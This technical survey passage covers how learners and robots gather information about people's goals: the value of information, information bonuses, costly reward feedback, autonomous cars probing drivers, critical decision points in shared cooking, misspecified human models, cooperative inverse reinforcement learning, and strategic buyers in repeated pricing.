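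Exact planning is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Good approximations are also hard to find. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that some versions of the problem with no limit on the number of steps are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Dobson and colleagues give a much faster approximate method for the special case in which a guess based on a single observation has at least a fixed chance of identifying the hidden state, whatever that state is.

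### Information that is worth nothing

The value of information is the improvement in the expected outcome from having an answer before deciding. It differs from information gain, which measures only how much the answer reduces uncertainty. For a probe with accuracy q, the merging car gains

value = 0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 30 = 18q − 12

if this is positive, and nothing otherwise. The value reaches zero at an accuracy of two-thirds.

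| Accuracy of the probe | Information gain (bits) | Chance of yielding if the driver slows down | Value (points) | Value per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.06 | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 86% | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 93% | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 6.0 | 6.2 |

A probe that is 65% accurate gives the car some information about the driver. But even after the more encouraging response, the chance that the driver will yield is only 74%, so the car waits whichever response it sees.

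Two such probes are worth about 1.1 points together if their errors are independent, although each alone is worth nothing. If the driver slows down both times, the chance of yielding rises to 84% and the car should merge. A learner that values only one probe at a time would miss this gain because it would never make the first probe.

In the 1970s, Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that, for a certain class of problems, acting on the best guess is optimal only if actions don't affect how much the controller learns. Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in the argument and gave a counterexample. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) show that, in a simple control problem, learning makes no difference to the current choice if the expected future cost is the average of some fixed function of the unknown quantity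 θ. For example, if the future cost will be θ² whatever the controller does, measuring θ more accurately changes the controller's forecast of that cost but doesn't reduce the average cost.

### Adding a bonus for information

Since planning over beliefs is usually too hard, many systems instead add a bonus for information to the task reward:

score = expected task reward + β × information gain

The weight β sets how many points of task reward the learner will give up for one bit of information. Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, use a version of this weighted bonus for a car changing lanes, based on the expected distance between the car's beliefs before and after an action. The car plans as if its belief would stay the same, which is much quicker than following every way the belief might change. They also multiply the bonus by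 the probability that an expert driver would take the same action in that situation, because people felt unsafe when the car cut in at close range.

Chen and colleagues proved that, with a suitable weight, this method does nearly as well as exact planning on all but a limited number of steps. The result guarantees little for a single merge, which may be over within that number of steps.

The last column of the table shows why the weight is hard to set. β would have to be 9.0 points per bit to value the 80% accurate probe correctly, but 6.2 for the perfect one. At 8.2, which is right for the 90% accurate probe, the car would give up as much as half a point to use the 65% accurate one. The right weight also depends on the stakes. If every gain and loss in the example were ten times as large, the probes would provide the same number of bits but be worth ten times as much.

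### Rewards that the learner must pay to see

The same problem arises when feedback is expensive. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but having doctors assess each patient costs £5,000. A patient benefits or suffers whether or not anyone pays for the assessment. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a 2016 workshop) studies learners in this position. At each step, the learner picks an action and decides whether to pay a fixed cost to see its reward. Unseen rewards still count towards the total.

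Common rules for exploration fail here:

- An optimistic learner assumes that uncertain rewards are high and acts as if that were true. If it already knows the rewards, paying to see them is a waste, so it never pays.
- Thompson sampling picks one plausible set of rewards at random and acts as if it were correct, so it never pays either.
- Q-learning estimates the total reward that follows each action. Taking an action and paying always scores lower than taking the same action without paying, so Q-learning learns not to pay.
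- A learner that calculates the value of one more observation often gets zero, because a single observation rarely changes which option looks best. It stops too early, like the car with the 65% accurate probe.

When the learner chooses repeatedly between the same few options, the best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. If it isn't worth paying now, it won't be worth it at the next step, when the learner knows no more and has less time left to use the answer. Krueger and colleagues' rule for when to stop looks ahead to a whole series of observations. The learner keeps paying as long as

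cost per observation × observations needed to change its mind < α × expected loss from committing now

where α is a constant that the user sets. In their simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different costs.

When feedback carries a penalty, learning is slower even with the best strategy. In the worst case, the total loss over n steps grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when the learner can see rewards without a penalty. Ignoring constants, that is a loss of 464 instead of 100 over 10,000 steps. An ordinary learner comparing two nearly equal options loses at most the small difference between them on each try, but a learner penalized for feedback loses the full penalty every time.

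When actions lead from one state to another, some rewards are never worth observing. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for being there can't help a player choose a move. Schulze and Evans therefore look for information about the best policy, whereas Sadigh and colleagues chose questions that reveal the reward function.

Schulze and Evans' method approximates planning over beliefs by simulating possible futures, in a setting where each observation carries a penalty. An existing algorithm that planned this way requested far too few observations. Its simulated learners didn't use the information they requested, so requesting it seemed pointless. Letting them learn during the simulation largely solved this. The new method was near-optimal on small problems. On larger ones, it beat Q-learning with special rules for when to request an observation, but it was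 hard to scale up.

Later work covers cases where an agent must do more than accept a penalty to see a reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes an agent in a corridor with a small coin nearby on its left and a large coin further away on its right. To see what a coin is worth, the agent must first push a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent goes left every time. It never sees either coin's value, so it keeps treating them as equally good and picks the nearer one.

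Parisi and colleagues' solution is to separate exploring from collecting rewards. From time to time, the agent sets out to try the combination of state and action it has tried least, regardless of the rewards it expects. In their experiments, this was the only one of six methods that usually found the best policy in every environment. However, it does not account for whether a reward is worth observing, so the agent may give up reward to observe many rewards that don't matter.

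The method also assumes that the agent can see every reward under some conditions. If a reward can never be seen, an optimistic agent may keep returning to its location forever. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, had the agent assume the worst about any reward it hasn't seen, but set aside some episodes to look for those it can see. They proved the first bound on how many steps such an agent needs, and their method beat the earlier one on 43 of 48 test problems and tied on the other five. However, the agent may pass up a large reward because it can never check that the reward is there. The new method also has to count visits to each state, so it only works when there are few enough states to list.

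### Noise, trivia and needless probing

Parisi and colleagues warn that exploration bonuses are sensitive to noise, and that a large bonus can keep an agent exploring for too long. Suppose a screen in a robot's workplace shows the result of a fair coin flip every second. If the bonus rewards surprise, each flip adds one bit, and the robot could watch forever. A bonus for information gain is safer. If the robot starts with no idea how biased the coin is, the first flip provides 0.28 bits about the bias and the hundredth only about 0.007. This works only if the robot's beliefs update properly, which they may not if a set of neural networks represents them.

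A screen that shows a stranger's phone number every second is harder to deal with. Each number is real information that the robot didn't have, so the bonus never fades, but none of the numbers will help it do its job. One remedy is to give the bonus only for information about something specific that affects the task, such as whether the other driver will yield.

Even then, the learner can keep probing after the answer has stopped affecting its decision. Suppose the car is already 99% sure that the other driver will yield. If it probes again with 90% accuracy and the driver doesn't slow down, the chance of yielding is still 92%, so the car merges anyway. The probe has no value for the decision, but it still provides 0.025 bits of information. With β at 8.2, the car would give up as much as 0.2 points to get them.

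In this example the waste is limited. There is less than one bit to learn about the driver, so the bonuses can't add up to more than about 8 points on average, however many probes the car makes. A household robot could find thousands of things to learn about its owner, most of them irrelevant to its work, and could go on asking for years. A badly designed bonus may even reward a learner for changing what people want. To avoid needless questions, a learner can check whether any likely series of answers would change what it does. It has to consider a series because a single answer may change nothing even when two together would.

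## Acting so that another agent reveals its goal

How a driver reacts when another car edges towards their lane depends on what the car does and on the driver's internal state, such as how closely they are watching the road. A self-driving car can't see the driver's attention, but it controls its own movements. It can therefore choose the action to which attentive and distracted drivers would react most differently. Suppose the car considers the two kinds of driver equally likely and expects these reactions:

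| Car's action | Chance that an attentive driver slows down | Chance that a distracted driver slows down | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in its own lane | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Drift slightly towards the driver's lane | 50% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Edge clearly into the lane | 90% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Swerve in front of the driver | 99% | 90% | 0.03 |

The last column uses the same formula as BALD. Edging clearly into the lane is the best probe, because staying put gives the driver nothing to react to and swerving makes almost everyone brake.

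### Probing drivers in traffic

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner on this idea. The car repeats four steps:

1. For each possible internal state φ, predict how the person would respond to a candidate plan covering the next few moments.
2. Score the plan by how much those responses would reduce the entropy of the car's belief about φ, and by how well the car would drive.
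3. Carry out the first action of the best plan.
4. Observe the person's reaction, update the belief and plan again.

The update is Bayes' rule, with the car's own action included in the probability of the reaction:

new belief in φ ∝ old belief in φ × P(reaction | situation, car's action, φ)

This probability comes from the noisily rational model. The score of a plan is

score = H[belief now] − average of H[belief after the plan] + λ × driving reward

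where the average is over the internal states the car considers possible. This score is another version of the weighted bonus for information, except that λ multiplies the task reward instead of the information.

Predicting the response is the hardest part. Two drivers who react to each other are in effect playing a game. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) argues against solving it because that takes too much computation, the game usually has many solutions, and people don't reason that way in everyday tasks. The planner instead assumes that the person knows the car's next few moves and chooses the best response to them. This assumption excludes drivers who bluff, for example by speeding up in the hope that the car will abandon its plan.

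The planner improves a plan through small adjustments, so it needs to know how each adjustment would change the response. Suppose an attentive driver's reward for slowing by s when the car intrudes by d is −(s − 2d)², and a distracted driver's is −(s − 0.5d)². The attentive driver's best response is to slow by 2d and the distracted driver's is to slow by 0.5d, so each extra unit of intrusion moves their reactions 1.5 units further apart. With realistic rewards R, nobody can write the best response as a formula. But the slope of the person's reward is zero at the best response, and it must still be zero after a small change in the car's plan. This gives

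change in s per unit of d = −(∂²R/∂s∂d) / (∂²R/∂s²)

For the attentive driver in the example, this is −4 / −2 = 2, as expected.

Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function from demonstrations in a driving simulator. To represent a distracted driver, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions. Real distracted drivers want to avoid a crash as much as anyone, but they haven't seen the other car. The model may therefore predict their behaviour well enough while they are distracted but become inaccurate once they look up.

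The planner produced sensible probes in three situations without anyone programming them. On a highway, the car edged into the lane of the driver beside it. It braked when there was a driver behind it. At an intersection, it inched forward. When the driver turned out to be distracted, the driving reward made the car return to its lane, brake less, or stop and even reverse to make room.

### What eight drivers can show

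Sadigh and colleagues then tested the planner on eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove both while watching the road and while playing a game on a phone. They encountered two versions of the car, one that probed and one that passively observed. Averaged over both versions, the car's estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones. The probing version was more accurate than the passive one for both groups.

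Everyone drove in all the conditions, so differences between people can't explain this result, and eight people are enough to detect a large effect. For example, if probing made no difference, the results for all eight would point in the same direction in only one study in 128. The reported p-values are far smaller (below .0001), but the analysis seems to treat many moments of each drive as separate measurements, even though the car's belief at one moment depends heavily on its belief just before.

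Eight people are too few to rule out exceptions. Even if all eight reacted as the model predicted, as many as 31% of drivers might not. The participants were also young people in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody, and the car only had to distinguish two extreme levels of attention. The study also doesn't show that the car needed to calculate information gain. The passive car just waited at the intersection, so a fixed rule such as "edge forward a little" might have revealed as much as the calculation did.

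Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their models of people may be inaccurate, and they chose λ by trial and error. They assumed that a driver's internal state stays the same, although probing might make a cautious driver more aggressive. They didn't ask whether people accept being probed, and they wrote that safe exploration still needed work. They claimed that probing gives better estimates of the internal state, but they didn't claim that their planner makes better decisions overall. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) reported that probing also made the car more efficient.

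### What a person has had no chance to show

A learner that only watches can become confident in a wrong answer. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 m/s but was stuck behind a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s. When the self-driving car only watched, it estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.86 m/s, because the driver had no opportunity to go faster. When it alternated between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing, its estimate after 50 seconds was 23.56 m/s. The speeds it considered were about 1.2 m/s apart, so this estimate was off by roughly one step.

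This car chose the actions that most challenged its current belief. It measured the change in belief by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both the old and the new belief with their average:

divergence = ½ KL(old, average) + ½ KL(new, average)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also measures disagreement in a committee of models. Suppose a reaction lowers the probability that a driver is attentive from 90% to 50%. Entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, which is a loss under the score of Sadigh and colleagues but a change of 0.15 bits under the divergence-based score. The two scores differ less in planning than this example suggests, because entropy averaged over all the reactions the car expects never rises.

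The car then used its estimate to influence the driver. It was to slow down and block the driver if it estimated a desired speed above 23 m/s, and its estimate of 23.56 m/s only just passed that threshold. The driver changed lanes and then travelled 20% faster. In a second simulation, the car had to learn how large a gap the driver wanted to keep. It estimated 48 metres by probing and 109 metres by watching. Wang, Lyu and Dolan compared these estimates with the average gap of 42 metres on a real highway, which isn't necessarily what the simulated driver wanted.

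Alternating on a fixed schedule means that the car keeps probing even when it has little left to learn. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, use a form of dual control in which probing fades. The car's belief about a trait of the driver, such as aggressiveness, is a bell curve, and

clarity = 1 / (1 + variance)

Each plan carries a penalty of λ × (1 − clarity), averaged over its steps. The required safety margin also grows with the variance, so an uncertain car keeps a greater distance and gains more from probing. Suppose the variance starts at 1 and each probe adds 1 to the precision (1/variance). The first probe raises clarity from 0.5 to 0.67 and the second to 0.75, but the ninth adds only about 0.01.

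They proved that the information penalty makes the car give up at most λ × (1 − clarity) in safety and driving performance, apart from errors in solving the planning problem. A car that is nearly certain about a driver therefore gives up very little to learn more. However, the penalty doesn't depend on whether learning more about the driver would change what the car does.

In 500 simulated merges, this method succeeded 94.6% of the time and collided 1.2% of the time, compared with 86.6% and 3.0% for the paper's version of the planner from Sadigh and colleagues. Another dual-control method succeeded in 92.6% of merges and finished about half a second sooner than this one. The two-point difference in their success rates could easily be due to chance.

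Better probing accounts for only part of the improvement. In separate simulations, a version with fixed safety margins succeeded 86.7% of the time, a version that probed but didn't adjust its margins 88.2%, and the full method 92.9%. Knowing more about the driver seems to have helped most when the car could use that knowledge to drive less cautiously.

### Critical decision points

Probing is harder when people with different goals begin in the same way. Someone who fetches lettuce, tomatoes and onions could be making a salad or a stew, and the first clear sign may be whether they put kale in a bowl or a pan. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call the state where the person makes that choice a critical decision point.

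Their definition starts with a set of policies for each goal, representing the different ways a person might pursue it. The robot averages the policies for a goal to get the probability of each next action. It then adds up how much the goals disagree in state s after a history H:

M(s, H) = sum over all pairs of goals of D(next action under one goal, next action under the other)

D is any symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A state is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold. Averaging within each goal matters because the difference between two routes to the same salad may reveal nothing about whether the person wants a salad.

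Suppose there are four goals, and D is 1 when two goals lead to different actions and 0 when they lead to the same one. If every goal leads to a different action, D is 1 for all six pairs and M is 6. If all four lead to the same action, M is 0.

M doesn't depend on the robot's current belief, so it can be misleading. Suppose the robot already knows that the goal is A or B. In one state, A and B lead to the same action while C and D lead to two others. M is 5 there, but the robot would learn nothing from observing the action. In another state, only B leads to a different action from the rest. M is 3, but a single observation would show whether the goal is A or B.

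In the cooking task, the planner uses the belief after all. It imagines sequences of four moves, alternating between the robot and the person, and considers the five likeliest actions at each move, so it compares up to 625 sequences. It looks for sequences that would change its belief about the recipe and that contain general actions, meaning actions that are useful for many recipes. (The printed formula has the robot minimise both quantities, which would do the opposite, so some of its signs are presumably wrong.)

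While salad and stew are both still possible, the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients and leaves the bowl and the pan, so the person has to choose between them. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, explains why general actions have this effect. Nobody can repeat a completed action, so each shared step the robot takes leaves the person with fewer steps that don't reveal the goal. In the 2026 experiments, neither side could wait, either.

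Ghose and colleagues simulated 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average if neither side made a mistake. The robot and the person took turns, and only the person knew the recipe. If every extra step was a wasted turn by the robot, the results imply the following:

| Method | Extra steps | Share of the robot's turns wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history | 0.70 | 7% |
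| Information gain | 7.02 | 55% |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 | 67% |
| Bayesian delegation | 11.0 | 74% |

Bayesian delegation guesses the most likely recipe from the person's actions and helps with that one. Since many recipes share their first steps, its early guesses were often wrong. The version that ignored the history sometimes fetched combinations of items that no recipe uses.

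They also tried all four methods on a real robot arm, but only in two case studies, with one of the researchers as the partner. For a kale and tomato smoothie, their method took one extra step and the others took seven to ten. For a parfait with nuts and chocolate, it took three and the others took eight to ten. The method can therefore run on a real robot, but we can learn little from this about how ordinary cooks would respond, because the partner knew what the experiment was about.

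### Was the comparison fair to information gain?

The information-gain planner in this experiment tried to reduce uncertainty about the recipe. It also received a reward for actions that fitted the most likely recipe and a penalty for other actions. Early in the task, the most likely recipe is little more than a guess. Suppose the robot estimates a 25% chance that the person wants a smoothie, the highest for any dish, a 35% chance that the dish needs yogurt and a 60% chance that it needs water. Fetching water is more likely to help, but both actions earn the same reward because a smoothie needs both ingredients. This reward has the same weakness as the best-guess controller, which acts as if its estimate were correct.

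Ghose and colleagues blame information gain itself, arguing that the planner narrows down the recipes without accounting for whether it is converging on the right one. That can't be the whole explanation, because a robot that predicts people's reactions correctly becomes, on average, more confident in the right answer as it gains information. It learns nothing about the person's goal from its own actions until the person responds.

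The robot may have fetched an onion while the person was making a smoothie because of a flaw in how it estimated its future belief. It used a neural network that predicts a recipe from a sequence of actions. If that sequence included the robot's own planned actions, fetching an onion would make the network more confident about recipes with onions, and the robot would count this as information. Whether the sequence included those actions is unclear from the description of the planner.

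The comparison therefore shows that one combination of scores worked better than another, not that disagreement between policies is a better measure than information gain. Ghose and colleagues also tested the two parts of their score separately. A robot that only looked for general actions predicted the recipe well but wasted steps, while a robot that only tried to change its belief predicted poorly. Much of their method's advantage seems to come from the preference for general actions, which the information-gain planner didn't have. A fairer test would give both planners this preference. The setting also matters, because Sadigh and colleagues designed their method for driving, where avoiding a collision is useful whatever the other driver wants.

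### Probing an opponent

The same research group used critical decision points in a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The hider followed one of several routes to a hiding place. If it saw the seeker, it made an evasive move, then returned to its route. The seeker knew the possible routes but not which one the hider had chosen.

The seeker worked out in advance where the routes diverge. It then showed itself so that the hider would flee towards one of these points, and moved out of sight to watch which way the hider went next. Moving out of sight was as important as appearing, because a seeker that only chased the hider kept triggering the evasive move. That move looked the same whatever the hider's route, so the seeker's estimate of the route got worse.

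In all four simulated environments, this method caught the hider faster than chasing it or exploring at random. In a real room, with a researcher steering the hider, the method took 27 steps on average over 30 trials. Chasing took 24 more steps and random exploration took 39 more. Neither alternative planned for information gain, so these results don't answer the question about the cooking experiment. The hider also never changed its destination after seeing the seeker, though a person who suspected a trap might.

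### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods update a belief using the probability of the person's reaction under each hypothesis. If those probabilities are wrong, probing can make the belief less accurate than it would be with no evidence.

In the earlier example of the car that edges clearly into the next lane, the car's model predicts that 90% of attentive drivers and 20% of distracted ones will slow down. Suppose this driver is attentive but doesn't want to let the car in, and so slows down only 30% of the time. In the car's estimate, the odds that the driver is distracted rise eightfold each time they don't slow down and fall by a factor of 4.5 each time they do. After ten probes and three slowdowns, those odds are about 23,000 to 1. If the car had stayed in its lane, its estimate of the chance that the driver is distracted would still be 50%.

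More probing doesn't help, because the belief settles on whichever hypothesis best matches the observed reactions. In this example, any attentive driver who slows down less than 58% of the time will eventually look distracted. A more informative probe also magnifies errors. If the car only drifts slightly, a driver's failure to slow down multiplies the odds of distraction by 1.8, compared with 8 for the stronger probe. The planner chooses the stronger probe because its model predicts that each reaction will shift its belief further.

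Mistaking a distracted driver for an attentive one is more dangerous than mistaking an assertive driver for a distracted one, which at least makes the car cautious. If a distracted driver happens to slow down because of a bend in the road, the car's estimate of the probability that they are attentive rises from 50% to 82%, and then to 95% if the same thing happens again.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of a person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward function. But they also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model reliably helps.

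*Human irrationality* (2021) studied simulated people who made systematic mistakes, such as planning only a few steps ahead. A short-sighted person may go to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the two rewards are worth about the same. Using the wrong model of the person harmed the robot's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did.

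A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the robot mistakes the best available action for the worst one and updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

One safeguard is for the robot to keep estimating how well its model predicts the person. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), the robot does this by estimating β, the reliability in the noisily rational model, from the person's behavior. If the person keeps doing things that are unlikely under the model, low values of β become more probable. The robot's predictions then spread out, and it keeps further away. In one test, a person walked to a place that wasn't among the goals in the robot's model. The robot kept about the same minimum distance as robots with a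 fixed β, but finished several seconds sooner.

A simpler version of this safeguard adds a third hypothesis, "neither", under which the driver slows down half the time whatever the reason. Suppose "neither" starts at 10% and the other two hypotheses at 45% each. If the driver slows down in five of ten probes, "neither" rises to 66%, but it would reach only 15% if it had started at 1%. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) likewise found that a robot with too much initial trust in its model has more trouble detecting that the model is wrong.

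This works only when the person's behaviour fits none of the other hypotheses. The assertive driver slowed down in three out of ten probes, which fits "distracted" rather well. After the ten probes, "distracted" has a probability of 89% and "neither" has 11%.

Few of the probing experiments could have revealed such errors. The simulated cooks in the study by Ghose and colleagues followed the same recipes used to train the robot's predictor. The driver simulated by Wang, Lyu and Dolan is a somewhat better test, because it followed a standard traffic model instead of the reward function that the car assumed. The best evidence comes from the eight people in the study by Sadigh and colleagues, because their reactions were not simulated.

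Using more than one kind of probe can expose some of these errors. An assertive driver who won't let a car merge will still brake if the car directly ahead brakes, whereas a distracted driver may not respond to either. A planner whose model includes only attentive and distracted drivers has no particular reason to try both probes. Someone has to think of assertive drivers first, or notice from the conflicting reactions that the model is missing a type of driver.

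## Learning from agents that know they are being studied

The planners that probe drivers assume people react to the car without considering what it will learn from their reaction. Someone who knows a learner is watching may act differently, depending on what the learner will do with the information. People have a reason to teach a household robot their tastes so that it can serve them better, but customers have a reason to hide how much they would pay from a shop that is trying to find out.

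### Teaching a robot that shares the goal

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do a task as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this assumption rules out teaching. For example, someone who makes coffee efficiently won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Neither gets anything extra for teaching or learning, so the person teaches and the robot learns only because the robot will then serve the person better.

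For example, suppose a person needs office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to them and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, the best two items are two staples, worth 1.02, compared with 1 for one of each. But a robot that expects the person simply to do the task well will conclude from two staples that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each, the robot will conclude that they value both equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person therefore loses 0.02 on their own two items but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

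Over both stages, the person's total is

two staples, then 90 staples: 92 × (1 − θ)

one of each, then 50 of each: 51

The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Teaching adds only about 0.27 on average to a total of about 69 in this example, because only one person in nine has a θ in that range.

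Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid and then leaving it to act alone. To find a good teaching route, they maximised

reward of the route − η × (distance between the route's features and those the robot expects)²

The expected features are averaged over the routes the robot would predict for someone with that reward function, and η sets how much reward the person gives up to be understood. In one example, the grid had two high-reward areas. A person who just did the task well went to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. The teaching route visited both. Over 500 random reward functions, teaching routes led to more accurate estimates and helped the robot perform better.

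The robot in these simulations assumed that the person was doing the task with some random mistakes, not teaching it. It learned most when it expected a moderate number of mistakes, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a route, and one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many reward functions that have the same best route.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the game exponentially easier to solve by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. In the larger problems this made solvable, the person still taught, and the robot did better by interpreting the person's actions as teaching. But such a solution is a pair of matching strategies, one for the person and one for the robot, and nobody can program a real person to follow theirs.

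### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A robot that assumes a person is teaching it draws stronger conclusions from that person's actions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching walks on the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

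Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. The probability falls to 33% if the robot assumes the person isn't teaching, and to zero if it assumes they are. If the person was just walking somewhere, the robot that assumes teaching will be certain that the grass is forbidden, and it will be wrong a third of the time.

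Milli and Dragan proved a ranking that holds in every game where the person and the robot share the same payoff U:

U(T, T) ≥ U(T, N) ≥ U(N, N) ≥ U(N, T)

The first letter shows whether the person teaches (T) or not (N), and the second shows which of these the robot assumes. The proof has three steps. With a teacher, the robot does at least as well if it assumes teaching. If the robot assumes no teaching, a teacher does at least as well as a non-teacher, because teachers adapt to that robot. With a non-teacher, the robot does at least as well if it assumes no teaching.

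Assuming no teaching therefore has the better worst case, but it may still be worse on average. For example, payoffs of 100, 60, 50 and 49 satisfy the ranking. If half of all people teach, a robot that assumes teaching gets 100 or 49, an average of 74.5, while one that assumes no teaching gets 60 or 50, an average of 55. Only data on real people can show which assumption is better in practice.

Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who had moved across a grid towards a goal in an earlier experiment. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and they also earned the points the learner later scored. These people often looped over safe tiles or visited several safe colours.

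The robot that assumed people were teaching often inferred the wrong reward function when they weren't. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, it was wrong slightly more often than the robot that assumed they weren't, though that difference could be due to chance. One reason is that only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. In simulations, this mixture reduced the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching to 90%, which was still higher than the other robot's accuracy. Real people must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too.

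A model that combined teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted people's moves much better, but it didn't improve the robot's guesses. This can happen when a model gets better at predicting behaviour that already makes the goal obvious but worse at interpreting ambiguous behaviour. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of relying on a detailed theory of how people teach.

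### A buyer who refuses a good price

A buyer values an item at 8, and a shop offers it at 6 to find out whether they would pay that much. If they buy, the shop will charge 8 next time. If they refuse, it will charge 4. The buyer knows this, and gives the next round a weight of δ relative to this one:

buy now: (8 − 6) + δ × (8 − 8) = 2

refuse now: 0 + δ × (8 − 4) = 4δ

If δ is above one half, the buyer refuses. The shop wrongly concludes that the buyer values the item at less than 6, and it earns 4 over the two rounds. An honest buyer would have paid 14 (assuming that they still buy at 8, where they only break even). If the shop had ignored the answer and charged 6 both times, it would have earned 12, which is 8 more than it did.

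The shop can try to allow for this. If δ is 0.9, everyone who values the item at less than 9.60 refuses to pay 6, so a refusal shows only that the value is below 9.60. But a shop that understands this has less reason to drop the price to 4 after a refusal. If it changes its pricing, the buyer's best response also changes.

The classic case of what economists call the ratchet effect is a factory in a planned economy whose target rises after every good year. Its managers hold back output to keep the next target low, so the planners never find out what the factory can produce.

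In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) worked out how much a seller must lose in this way. They studied online advertising, where one advertiser may buy thousands of ad slots a day, often with no rival bidder. Standard learning algorithms guarantee nearly as much revenue as the best fixed price would have earned, given the buyer's actual answers. That guarantee is worthless if the buyer refuses everything above one cent, because one cent is then the best fixed price. Amin and colleagues therefore compared the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer.

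They assumed that the seller announces its pricing algorithm in advance and that the buyer then responds in the most profitable way. If values and prices are between 0 and 1, then for every algorithm there is some buyer for whom

seller's loss ≥ (1 + γ + γ² + …) / 12

The sum has one term for each round, and γ is the buyer's discount factor, which was δ in the shop example. If γ is 0.9, the sum never exceeds 10, so the bound stays below 1 however long the two trade. If γ is 1, the sum equals the number of rounds, so the seller loses at least a twelfth of a unit per round.

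The seller can still learn what a perfectly patient buyer is willing to pay by picking prices at random and ignoring all earlier answers, because the buyer then has no reason to lie. But once the seller uses the information to set prices, the buyer can respond in a way that cancels the advantage.

With impatient buyers, the seller can do better. One of the algorithms that Amin and colleagues propose starts at the highest price, cuts it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. Buying then can't lead to a higher price later, so the buyer's only reason to refuse is to get the next cut. Over 10,000 rounds, the recommended cut is about 1%. If the buyer always values the item at 0.8, an honest buyer would pay 8,000 in total at the best fixed price. The most profitable strategy for the buyer leads to these results:

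| Buyer's γ | Refusals before the first purchase | Price from then on | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.73 | 7,250 |
| 0.99 | 92 | 0.40 | 3,967 |
| 0.999 | 263 | 0.07 | 711 |

If the buyer's value varies from round to round, a second algorithm tests every price for a fixed number of rounds, then charges the one that earned the most. It repeats this in longer and longer phases. The buyer has no reason to lie after the tests, because its answers then don't affect later prices. Lying during the tests means missing good purchases, and an impatient buyer won't miss many for a discount that comes much later. So the seller has a reason to test for longer than it would need to with an honest buyer.

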